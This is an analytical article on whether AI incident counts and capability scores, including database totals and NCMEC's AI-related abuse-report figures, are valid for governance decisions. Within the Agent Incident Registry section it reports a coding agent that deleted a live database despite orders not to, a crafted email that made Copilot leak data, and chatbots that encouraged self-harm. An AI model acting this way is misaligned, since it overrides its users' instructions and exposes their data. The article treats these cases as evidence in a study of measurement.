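# Measurement Validity of AI Incident Counts and Capability Metrics Used in Governance

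## What makes a measurement good enough for a decision

Measurement validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a number for a particular decision. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. It matters to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators, regulators and companies base decisions on numbers about AI systems. Some of these numbers are counts of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Others are measures of capability, such as a model's score on a test or the amount of computation used to train it.

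The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025 in which the sender had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI". The press release for a Senate bill cited news coverage of that figure as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University explained in her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports involved no AI-generated material.

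As a count of ticked boxes, 485,000 was fine. The trouble began when people read it as a count of something else.

### Constructs and indicators

Social scientists distinguish between constructs and indicators. A construct is something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, poverty or "dangerous capability". An indicator is something observable that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these terms to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argued that measurement modelling, the practice of stating and testing the assumptions that link an indicator to its construct, was "largely missing" from computer science, and that people in the field tended to treat the two as the same thing.

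In one of their examples, American healthcare providers used software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra help to people with complex conditions. The designers used the expected cost of care as the indicator of need. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. The selection would have gone wrong even if the cost predictions had been perfectly accurate.

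Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) separates criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which need a stand-in. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion. High accuracy supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it does little to support the claim that the model is intelligent.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, a systematized concept (the definition chosen for the purpose), the measuring instrument, and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning practitioners appear to jump straight from the loose concept to the instrument. NCMEC's checkbox had a similar weakness in practice, since companies ticked it both for newly generated images and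 for known images of real victims they had found in training data.

### Reliability, and validity for a use

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience who was rated by a "value-added" model, which infers a teacher's quality from changes in pupils' test scores. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and nobody should base a decision about his job on either score. Reliability is not enough on its own, because an indicator of the wrong thing can give the same result every time. A good instrument can also give different results when the thing it measures changes, as when adults get shorter with age or developers update an AI model between tests.

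Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American exam maker Educational Testing Service, gave the account of validity that best suits governance. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) he wrote that validity is "not a property of the test" but of the meaning people give the scores and any action that follows from that meaning. He counted almost any summary of observations as a score, including the school dropout rate, so his account covers counts of AI incidents. Michael Kane, a validity theorist also at the Educational Testing Service, added a point regulators easily miss, that evidence justifying an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use based on that interpretation.

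Crash reports can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running. The agency wants to find safety defects, and a single detailed report can be very useful for that even if many others never arrive. Ranking the companies would require assuming that they all learn of their crashes equally often and that their fleets drove similar distances on similar roads. NHTSA collects no mileage under the order, and it warns that a maker whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. When it first released the figures, in June 2022, it stated that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". A comparison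 would need something like the mileage data that MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, pooled from several carmakers for a study of driver-assistance systems.

Messick named two general ways a measurement can go wrong, and a crash count has both problems. The first, construct underrepresentation, is leaving out part of what the measurement is meant to capture (the construct), as happens when a maker never hears of a crash. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, is variation caused by something other than the construct, here the quality of the car's data link. Messick's example was a test of subject knowledge on which poor readers lose marks because the questions are hard to read.

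Not everyone accepts this account. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, found no widespread professional consensus on what the word means. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares Messick and Kane's view with two rivals. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observations, and validated a test by checking whether its scores correlate as the network predicts. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's view for language models. He objects that Messick and Kane extend validity to include the ethics of using a test but offer little help in determining what the test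 measures.

The complaint is fair when the construct is as contested as reasoning. It has less force when an official already has a number and must make a decision, and Freiesleben allows that his preferred account would need ideas from Messick and Kane to address the legal or ethical implications of scores. Messick also answers part of the complaint. If a test correctly describes a difference between people and the resulting decision hurts some of them, he regarded the harm as a problem of social policy. He counted it against the measurement only when it came from something the test left out or wrongly included.

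### What goes into a count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things. One can write them as a product:

**reported count = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting probability**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure is how often an opportunity turns into harm. Reporting probability is the chance that a harm ends up in the count.

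Incident counts can rise sharply even when a product causes less harm per use. Suppose, as an invented example, that use of an AI product doubles in a year, harms per use fall by 20%, and the share of harms reported rises from 10% to 15%. The number of reported incidents would then be 2.4 times as high as the year before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | × 2 |
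| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1.0 | 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Harms that occurred | 1,000 | 1,600 | × 1.6 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 100 | 240 | × 2.4 |

Reports rise 2.4-fold although each use has become safer. Dividing reports by the number of uses still gets the direction wrong, because 2.4 divided by 2 is 1.2, an apparent 20% increase in danger per use. Which row matters depends on the decision. The office that reads the reports needs 2.4 times the capacity, a service for victims should plan for 1.6 times as many of them, and a regulator checking whether the product's safeguards improved should use the 0.8 figure for risk per use.

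The factors also tend to move together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, so reports can climb alongside usage for reasons unrelated to harm. The reporting rate can fall later, when AI has become routine and a single incident no longer makes the news. One remedy is to use Google search interest to gauge public attention and so separate bursts of reporting from changes in risk, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does in a demonstration model.

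Something like the invented case seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The conversations that went badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports, rose from 2 to 12, so someone watching only the archive would have seen a sixfold increase.

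These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and because all of the estimated improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests of its models in difficult conversations. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that harm per use was rising. They labeled the remaining 32% or so "unclassifiable".

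The identity holds on average, and only if every report describes one real harm. Duplicates and false reports add to the count. The identity also gives every harm the same weight. Disaggregation addresses this by splitting a total into parts that mean different things, by type of event, by reporter or by affected group. NCMEC has since split its own total. Of 1.5 million reports with a generative-AI link in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of AI training data, and more than 182,000 of the others concerned offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made material.

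Rates need to be broken down as much as totals do. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 adult users and 10 in 10,000 teenage users, with 500,000 users in each group. The overall rate is 5.5 per 10,000. A year later, the rate of harm has risen 20% in both groups, but the chatbot now has 1.6 million adult users and 400,000 teenage users. The overall rate has fallen by more than a third, to about 3.4 per 10,000, because adults now make up 80% of users instead of half.

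### Error, bias and thresholds

Splitting a total leaves fewer cases in each part, which makes chance variation larger relative to the count. If reports arrive independently, the typical chance variation in a count is about its square root, which is 10 (10%) for a count of 100 and 100 (1%) for a count of 10,000. More data reduces this relative error but does not reduce bias, which is error that pushes the result in the same direction each time.

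Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain the difference between random and systematic error. Somebody who measures a person many times with an ordinary ruler will be a little off each time, but the average of the readings will approach the true height. On dating profiles, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles will be very precise but too high. The comparison between men and women will also be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

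A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. It normally accounts only for random error, so ten thousand incident reports give a narrow interval even if nine in ten harms went unreported. Bias distorts trends less, because a constant bias cancels when one year is compared with the next, as Mengesha and colleagues note in defence of their method. It did not cancel in the invented example because the reporting probability changed.

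Errors of either kind matter most near a threshold, a value at which a legal duty or safety measure begins to apply. Suppose a law imposes duties on any model that scores 50 or more on a hazard test, and the random error of a single run is typically 4 points. A model with a true score of 48 should be exempt, but it will score 50 or above in about 31% of runs. A model with a true score of 40 will do so in under 1%. Averaging 16 runs cuts the typical error to 1 point and the first model's chance of scoring 50 or above to about 2%.

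Suppose the testers also fail to draw out the model's best performance, which biases scores down by 5 points. A model with a true score of 52 should be subject to the duties, but a single run would identify it about 23% of the time. The average of 16 runs would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the extra testing makes the wrong legal outcome nearly certain.

The threshold for acting on a measurement should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and the two rarely do equal harm or fall on the same people. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its scans to be over-inclusive and accepted many false positives, and according to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC had to cope with the resulting flood. If missing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as burdening a harmless one, a regulator should act once the probability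 of danger passes 5%, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the regulator should wait for 50%. Evidence that puts the probability at 20% is therefore good enough for ordering another test, where a false alarm does little harm, but may be far too weak for a ban.

All of this assumes that the people who produce the number do not change their behavior in response to it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A regulator that fines companies for each reported incident gives them a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to detect fewer incidents. In the identity above, a lower reporting probability reduces the count just as a lower rate of harm does. Messick counted such consequences, intended or not, as evidence about validity. By that standard, a count that worked well for spotting problems needs to be validated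 again before anyone attaches a fine to it.

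## Public databases of AI incidents

Two public databases supply many of the AI incident counts that officials and journalists quote. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw on news reports, and both counts are rising. AIID has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, and 435 in a single month of early 2026.

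For the reasons given in the previous section, these increases alone do not show that AI is causing more harm. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of how news stories become database entries.

### From news story to entry

AIID relies on contributors to send in articles, court filings and social media posts, and on editors to decide which of them describe an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents. Most contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching for incidents.

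*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by the database's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part, so that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without it. Editors do not decide whether each allegation is true. A near harm is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the guide defines this narrowly. Editors include a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but they usually exclude one where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because its safeguard worked.

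The guide also distinguishes reports from incidents. Ten articles about one crash count as ten reports but one incident, and a lawsuit or recall that follows the crash goes under the same entry.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or irrelevant. The system groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so coverage of the same event a week or a year later can become a second incident, which AIID's rule about lawsuits prevents. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as AIID, and 5,312 hazards.

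Some of that difference is double counting, but a lot of it is not. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, another hand-curated list. They screened the OECD entries for actual harm and combined records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 6,129 found only in the monitor. Those 6,129 are about a third fewer than the monitor had listed some months earlier, since some entries were already in the other two databases and others repeated an event or described no harm. Even so, the monitor evidently finds thousands of incidents that volunteers miss.

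### Why the yearly totals move

Another count of AIID gave 346 incidents for 2025 instead of 362, most likely because the two counts used copies of the database from different days. Editors date an incident by when the harm occurred, not when they learned of it, so they were still adding 2025 incidents in 2026. They also merge duplicate entries. Atherton and McGregor warn that a downloaded copy stays fixed while the live site changes, and they ask researchers to record the date of the copy. AIID grew from 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues accessed it to 1,597 in a copy from 27 July 2026.

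The discrepancy has little effect on the trend, since the count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025 by one figure and 48% by the other. But the most recent year is always the least complete, so anyone comparing it with earlier years should use a single copy of the data and expect the latest count to grow.

AIID's series also dips in 2022, before the steep climb. AIID's own pages do not establish that the dip came from having too few editors that year. In Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023), *Editor's Story*, the editors describe a growing team and mention no shortfall. Two of them joined the staff in May and June 2022, Atherton began volunteering in June, and a fourth became an editor in November. AIID did have a backlog by December 2022, but *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes it as "issues" that did not meet the criteria for an incident,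 so clearing it would not have raised the incident count.

Incidents from early 2022 may still be undercounted, since most of the new editors arrived in the middle of the year. Editors file incidents under the date of the harm, so later editors could have filled the gap. But contributors mostly submit what they happen to be reading, which is rarely year-old news, so the gap may remain.

Editing capacity affects the totals. Atherton alone accounts for 902 new incidents on the AI Incident Database's leaderboard, roughly three in five of the whole collection. If he had taken a year off, the chart might well have shown a drop in incidents that could be misread as AI becoming safer.

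### Six filters between a harm and a count

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Each filter excludes a different kind of harm, and together they determine the reporting probability described in the previous section.

Incident databases miss harms that nobody can notice, such as those that are slow or spread thinly over many people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of recommendation algorithms that amplify misinformation or reinforce inequality, where the damage may be impossible to observe in any one person.

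A harm can be attributed to an AI system only if somebody recognises that the system caused it. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that a model made the decision, and someone who loses money to a cloned voice may go on believing it was a relative's. Algorithmic discrimination often goes unrecognised unless a lawsuit or an academic study reveals it.

At the recording stage, someone must write down the harm and keep the record. Crashes and hospital errors usually leave records, but sectors without a regulator often have no one responsible for keeping them.

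Public databases miss much of what companies know about incidents because the records often don't reach anyone who will report them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the lawyers suing it. He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. Governments also keep some incidents quiet, such as those connected with terrorism.

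Capture means that a published report enters the database. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) read mostly English-language news, although some use translation tools, so they can easily miss an event reported in a small country's local press.

The last filter is scope, which the editors set. AIID normally leaves out service outages, even when thousands of people complain, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. It also leaves out statistics about a pattern of harm that cannot be traced to particular events. A legal brief filed with citations invented by AI counts as an incident, but invented citations that a lawyer catches in a draft usually do not. These rules are sensible for a collection of harms, but someone who wants to know how often legal software invents citations will need another source.

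Losses compound across the six stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic harm such as a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a diffuse harm such as biased credit scoring has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes but only 1.6% of the credit cases would reach the database. If the two harms were equally common, the database would show 34 crashes for every credit case.

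### What one entry stands for

Even a complete database would leave open what counts as one incident, because many AI harms are not separate events. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to do harm, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor could defensibly count the scandal as one incident or count each family separately.

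AIID's rules sometimes allow a disinformation campaign and a single fake video from it to have separate entries, if the video is documented well enough to be useful on its own. This helps researchers searching for the video, but adding up the entries counts part of the campaign twice.

In the self-harm search by Mengesha and colleagues, AIID's matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Each of the 2024 entries was about one person's suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were composite stories. Two of the composite stories, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and a survey of harmful chatbot characters, covered thousands of instances. Mengesha and colleagues judged that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

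The OECD monitor overcounted cases. Its matches in the same search rose from 8 to 77, but many were composite stories or repeated coverage of the same deaths and lawsuits. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

| What one counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to 55,000 |
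| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD data | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

All four rows describe the same harm in the same two years. The researchers' estimate of chatbot conversations that went badly, from the previous section, grew by a factor of only 1.7. Someone could choose an accurate figure here either to alarm a legislature or to reassure it.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases still give a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because under-reporting is so severe that overcounting some incidents hardly matters. That seems right for questions such as whether a harm has ever happened, or has happened at least a dozen times. But a lower bound is a poor measure of change, because it can rise tenfold while the true number stays the same.

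### Who relies on the counts

The AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, charts yearly totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, also draws on such incident data. Mengesha and colleagues cite the Safety Report as a source for the claim that monitoring currently relies on raw counts, without standard definitions or any adjustment for how widely people use AI.

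Some analyses use shares of incidents instead of totals. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. A share does not grow just because the database does, but it still depends on which incidents get reported. The true share of harm from fakes is probably lower than half, because a fake video of a politician is public from the start and easy to report on, while a biased hiring tool does its damage in private.

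Insurers want something closer to a rate, like deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a rough estimate by comparing an incident index with a usage index. The incident index is the average of four series, each set to 1 in 2023: AIID's entries on generative and other advanced AI, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. It roughly doubled every year while the usage index grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. In a simpler comparison, AIID's entries about doubled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold.

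The analysts recalculated the result with one or two of the series left out, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the fall does not depend on any single series. This check cannot detect a bias common to several series, and the analysts suspect that a growing share of harms never reaches AIID. They call the index's construct validity weak because the index mixes actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and unproven claims in court.

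The ratio of incidents to business spending fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the share of harms recorded in AIID had dropped by more than nine-tenths in two years. That is hard to believe, so some of the improvement is probably real. But most of the incidents in the index involve consumers, and business spending is a poor measure of how much consumers use chatbots. The ratio also leaves out the size of losses, which insurers need to know as much as their frequency, so the direction it shows is plausible but it gives no basis for setting premiums.

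Studies of company filings rely less on the databases. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies on American stock markets. They then searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, over the next 12 months. The filings specifically mentioned only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and reflected another 3 through a legal consequence, such as a court case. For 278 of the remaining 300, the filings contained only general language about AI risks. The few incidents that did appear tended to be expensive or to involve formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its robotaxi unit, Cruise.

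An incomplete list is good enough here because the question is what companies did about events that were already public. The 1.3% would be a poor estimate for AI incidents in general, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents and private companies are missing. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that an entry in AIID does not mean the law required disclosure. Companies must report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one embarrassing chatbot answer rarely matters to the value of a company as large as Alphabet.

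Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a looser test. They checked whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk involved in an incident, such as privacy or disinformation, either before or after the incident. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could check, the filings never mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large. Companies reported the incident itself in their filings in fewer than 2% of cases.

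### What the Agent Incident Registry cannot show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, systems that act through software tools. The records come from public disclosures between 2022 and 2026, and the paper is unusually plain about the limits of this data. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, although nobody documented any harm to a customer.

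Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This share mostly reflects where the records came from, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 reports of attacks and malfunctions in actual use, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion involving harm, the overall share would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer.

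The same mixture can produce a false pattern. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about simple assistants. Autonomy may be dangerous, but much of this gap arises because 33 of the 59 records about autonomous agents come from actual use, compared with 7 of the 83 about assistants. Within the records from actual use, harm occurred at nearly the same rate, in 30 of 33 for autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants.

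Kumar and colleagues conclude that the counts in their registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, which vendors are riskier or whether safeguards work. The registry does not record how many agents are running, people seldom report safeguards that held, and a malware campaign gets one record regardless of the number of victims. The researchers recommend using the registry to check tests against real events. For example, all 1,054 test cases in the security test set InjecAgent involve an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry do not, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent would miss that class of accidents.

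### The editors' reply

AIID's creators built it for learning from cases, which is a good answer to most of these criticisms. Paeth and colleagues describe its goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. An engineer designing a companion chatbot can look up what went wrong with earlier ones, and needs only a few well-documented cases to do so. Missing incidents are a loss for this purpose, but the missing denominator does not matter. Aviation has long used incident reports in the same way. NASA, whose voluntary system for reporting safety problems Kumar and colleagues take as a model, warns that the system's reports cannot show how often problems happen or establish a stable trend.

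McGregor, AIID's founder, describes the database as a collective memory of failures, but he also calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms". He tells companies' lawyers that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure this. Whether products are getting safer is a question about rates. A company could test it with its own records, because it knows how many people use its product and can log every complaint, whereas AIID's editors have only the stories that reach them.

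## Reports of AI-related child abuse material in the United States

American law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse material they know of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), so NCMEC does not have to find its cases in the news. The tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Compulsory reporting avoids several of the filters that keep harms out of the AI Incident Database, but it also allows one company's software to dominate a national statistic, as happened soon after NCMEC began counting reports related to AI.

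### One box on a form

The technical instructions for the CyberTipline form reserved its one "Generative AI" box for files that the sender believed to be AI-generated, but Pfefferkorn and her colleagues found that some companies also ticked it when a user had typed a request for abuse material or had tried to upload a known image as part of a prompt. A free-text field allowed companies to explain, but a company filing thousands of automated reports could leave it empty. NCMEC described this ambiguity to Pfefferkorn in a February 2025 interview.

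NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 it told the *New York Times* that it had received 485,000 in the first half of that year. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) later gave 440,419 for the same six months, compared with 6,835 in the first half of 2024.

Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports and OpenAI sent 75,000, so the two companies accounted for 94% of the total. Amazon's AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. A jump that large at one company suggests a change in what the company was doing, and someone should have asked about it before publishing the total.

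The *New York Times* headline said that AI-generated images were flooding the internet. Other outlets followed. Daily Voice's *AI-Created Child Sex Abuse 'Tsunami' Flooding Internet, Advocates Warn* (2025) said that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated material.

John Cornyn and Andy Kim, who repeated the figure, introduced S. 2381, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, in the Senate on 22 July 2025. The announcement from Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), switched from "AI-generated material" to "AI-related" reports within one sentence.

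The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on screening AI training data for known abuse material, and give some legal protection to companies that followed it. Amazon's reports came from screening of this kind that it was already doing. If the bill had become law and more companies had started scanning, the number of reports would have gone up, and anyone who read it as a count of AI-generated images would have concluded that the law was failing.

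The same announcement mentions better evidence for the sponsors' purpose, which does not depend on NCMEC's count. Stanford researchers had found more than 3,000 entries of likely abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators.

The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. In August the committee approved bills on children's use of chatbots and on AI toys, but its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention S. 2381.

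### What Amazon had found

Bloomberg explained Amazon's reports in January 2026, in a story that NDTV Profit (2026) reprinted. Amazon was collecting data from the public web to train its AI models, and it used software to check the data for known abuse images. Such software computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of images that child protection organisations have already identified. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material.

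For a few months the reports therefore gave another false impression, that training data contained hundreds of thousands of real abuse images, which alarmed the experts Bloomberg interviewed. On 22 April 2026 Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 reports its AI division filed in 2025 and judged 99.60% to be false positives. Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports and kept 4,376.

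Most of the software's reports can be wrong even if it makes few mistakes per file. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the lowest number the word allows, the software wrongly flagged about 1 item in 1,800. Only about 2 items in a million were real matches, so false alarms far outnumbered them. Software with a hundredth as many false alarms would still have produced some 11,000 wrong reports alongside the 4,376 correct ones.

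Amazon's loose matching threshold made sense for cleaning a dataset, because discarding a million harmless files out of billions does almost no damage to a model, while missing an abuse image is serious. The problem was using the same threshold to decide what to send to NCMEC, whose staff and police contacts have to deal with each report.

Pfefferkorn summarised NCMEC's reply to her on 30 January. NCMEC said it had begun a rebuild of its reporting system that would take several years and allow more detailed categories. But it pointed out that companies decide what information to give, and that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes. Staca Shehan, a vice-president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that companies must report what they know of, but that the law does not require them to send timely, substantive or consistent information (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026).

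If the reporting form had offered both "AI-generated" and "found in training data" as options, Amazon would have had to choose between them, and the total would have been much harder to misread. NCMEC is right, however, that a better form cannot make a company fill it in.

Pressure on the companies brought improvements sooner than the rebuild did. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight of them in April 2026, after NCMEC told him that none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained anything the police could act on (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026). By August, Amazon employees were checking matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports included source addresses and the files themselves (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, 2026). NCMEC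 had already noticed improvements at Amazon early in the year, so Bloomberg's story may also have contributed.

The new practice also makes report counts from before and after the change hard to compare. Amazon may file a few thousand reports in 2026 after filing a million in 2025, and a comparison with the original 2025 total would then falsely suggest that AI-related abuse had collapsed.

### The revised total for 2025

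NCMEC first broke down its 2025 figures on 31 March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). After Amazon's retractions, NCMEC cut the total from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000" on its statistics page, *Generative AI (GAI)*. It gives nearly all of these figures as minimums, such as "more than 12,000".

| Reports with a generative-AI link, 2025 | March 2026 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division | 1,100,000 | removed |
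| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file, no text prompt included | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 | 200,000 |
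| **Sum of the parts** | **1,430,000** | **397,000** |
| **Total that NCMEC states** | **1,500,000** | **more than 400,000** |

The minimums for the six revised categories sum to 397,000, which is consistent with a total a little over 400,000. The March categories fell about 70,000 short of the total. Only the last category grew between the two versions, by roughly the same amount, so NCMEC probably put the unassigned reports there. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million, so the two official totals for the same year differ by a factor of nearly four.

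In about half of the reports in the revised total, nobody can say what the AI did. The 182,000 reports that NCMEC attributes to offenders consist of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so that figure depends heavily on the last group.

"Engaging with" a file could include uploading an abuse image to a chatbot that refuses to do anything with it. It is also unclear whether these users wrote no prompt or the companies left the prompts out of their reports. The second explanation is plausible for at least some reports, because xAI, which filed over 135,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025, has since begun to include prompts.

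The clearer categories alone contain 37,000 reports of people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated material. Adding the 145,000 gives NCMEC's figure of 182,000, and assuming that every unexplained report also belongs there raises the total to 382,000. NCMEC's figure is a reasonable reading, but the data are also consistent with a figure a fifth as large or twice as large.

Even the low end is hard to reconcile with Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume" and that there had never been a massive increase. She relied on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in very small volumes. McNulty may have meant reports from scans of training data, because an NCMEC official said in the same article that other companies scanning such data had made only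 "a handful of reports". However, NCMEC's breakdown lists 12,000 of those reports.

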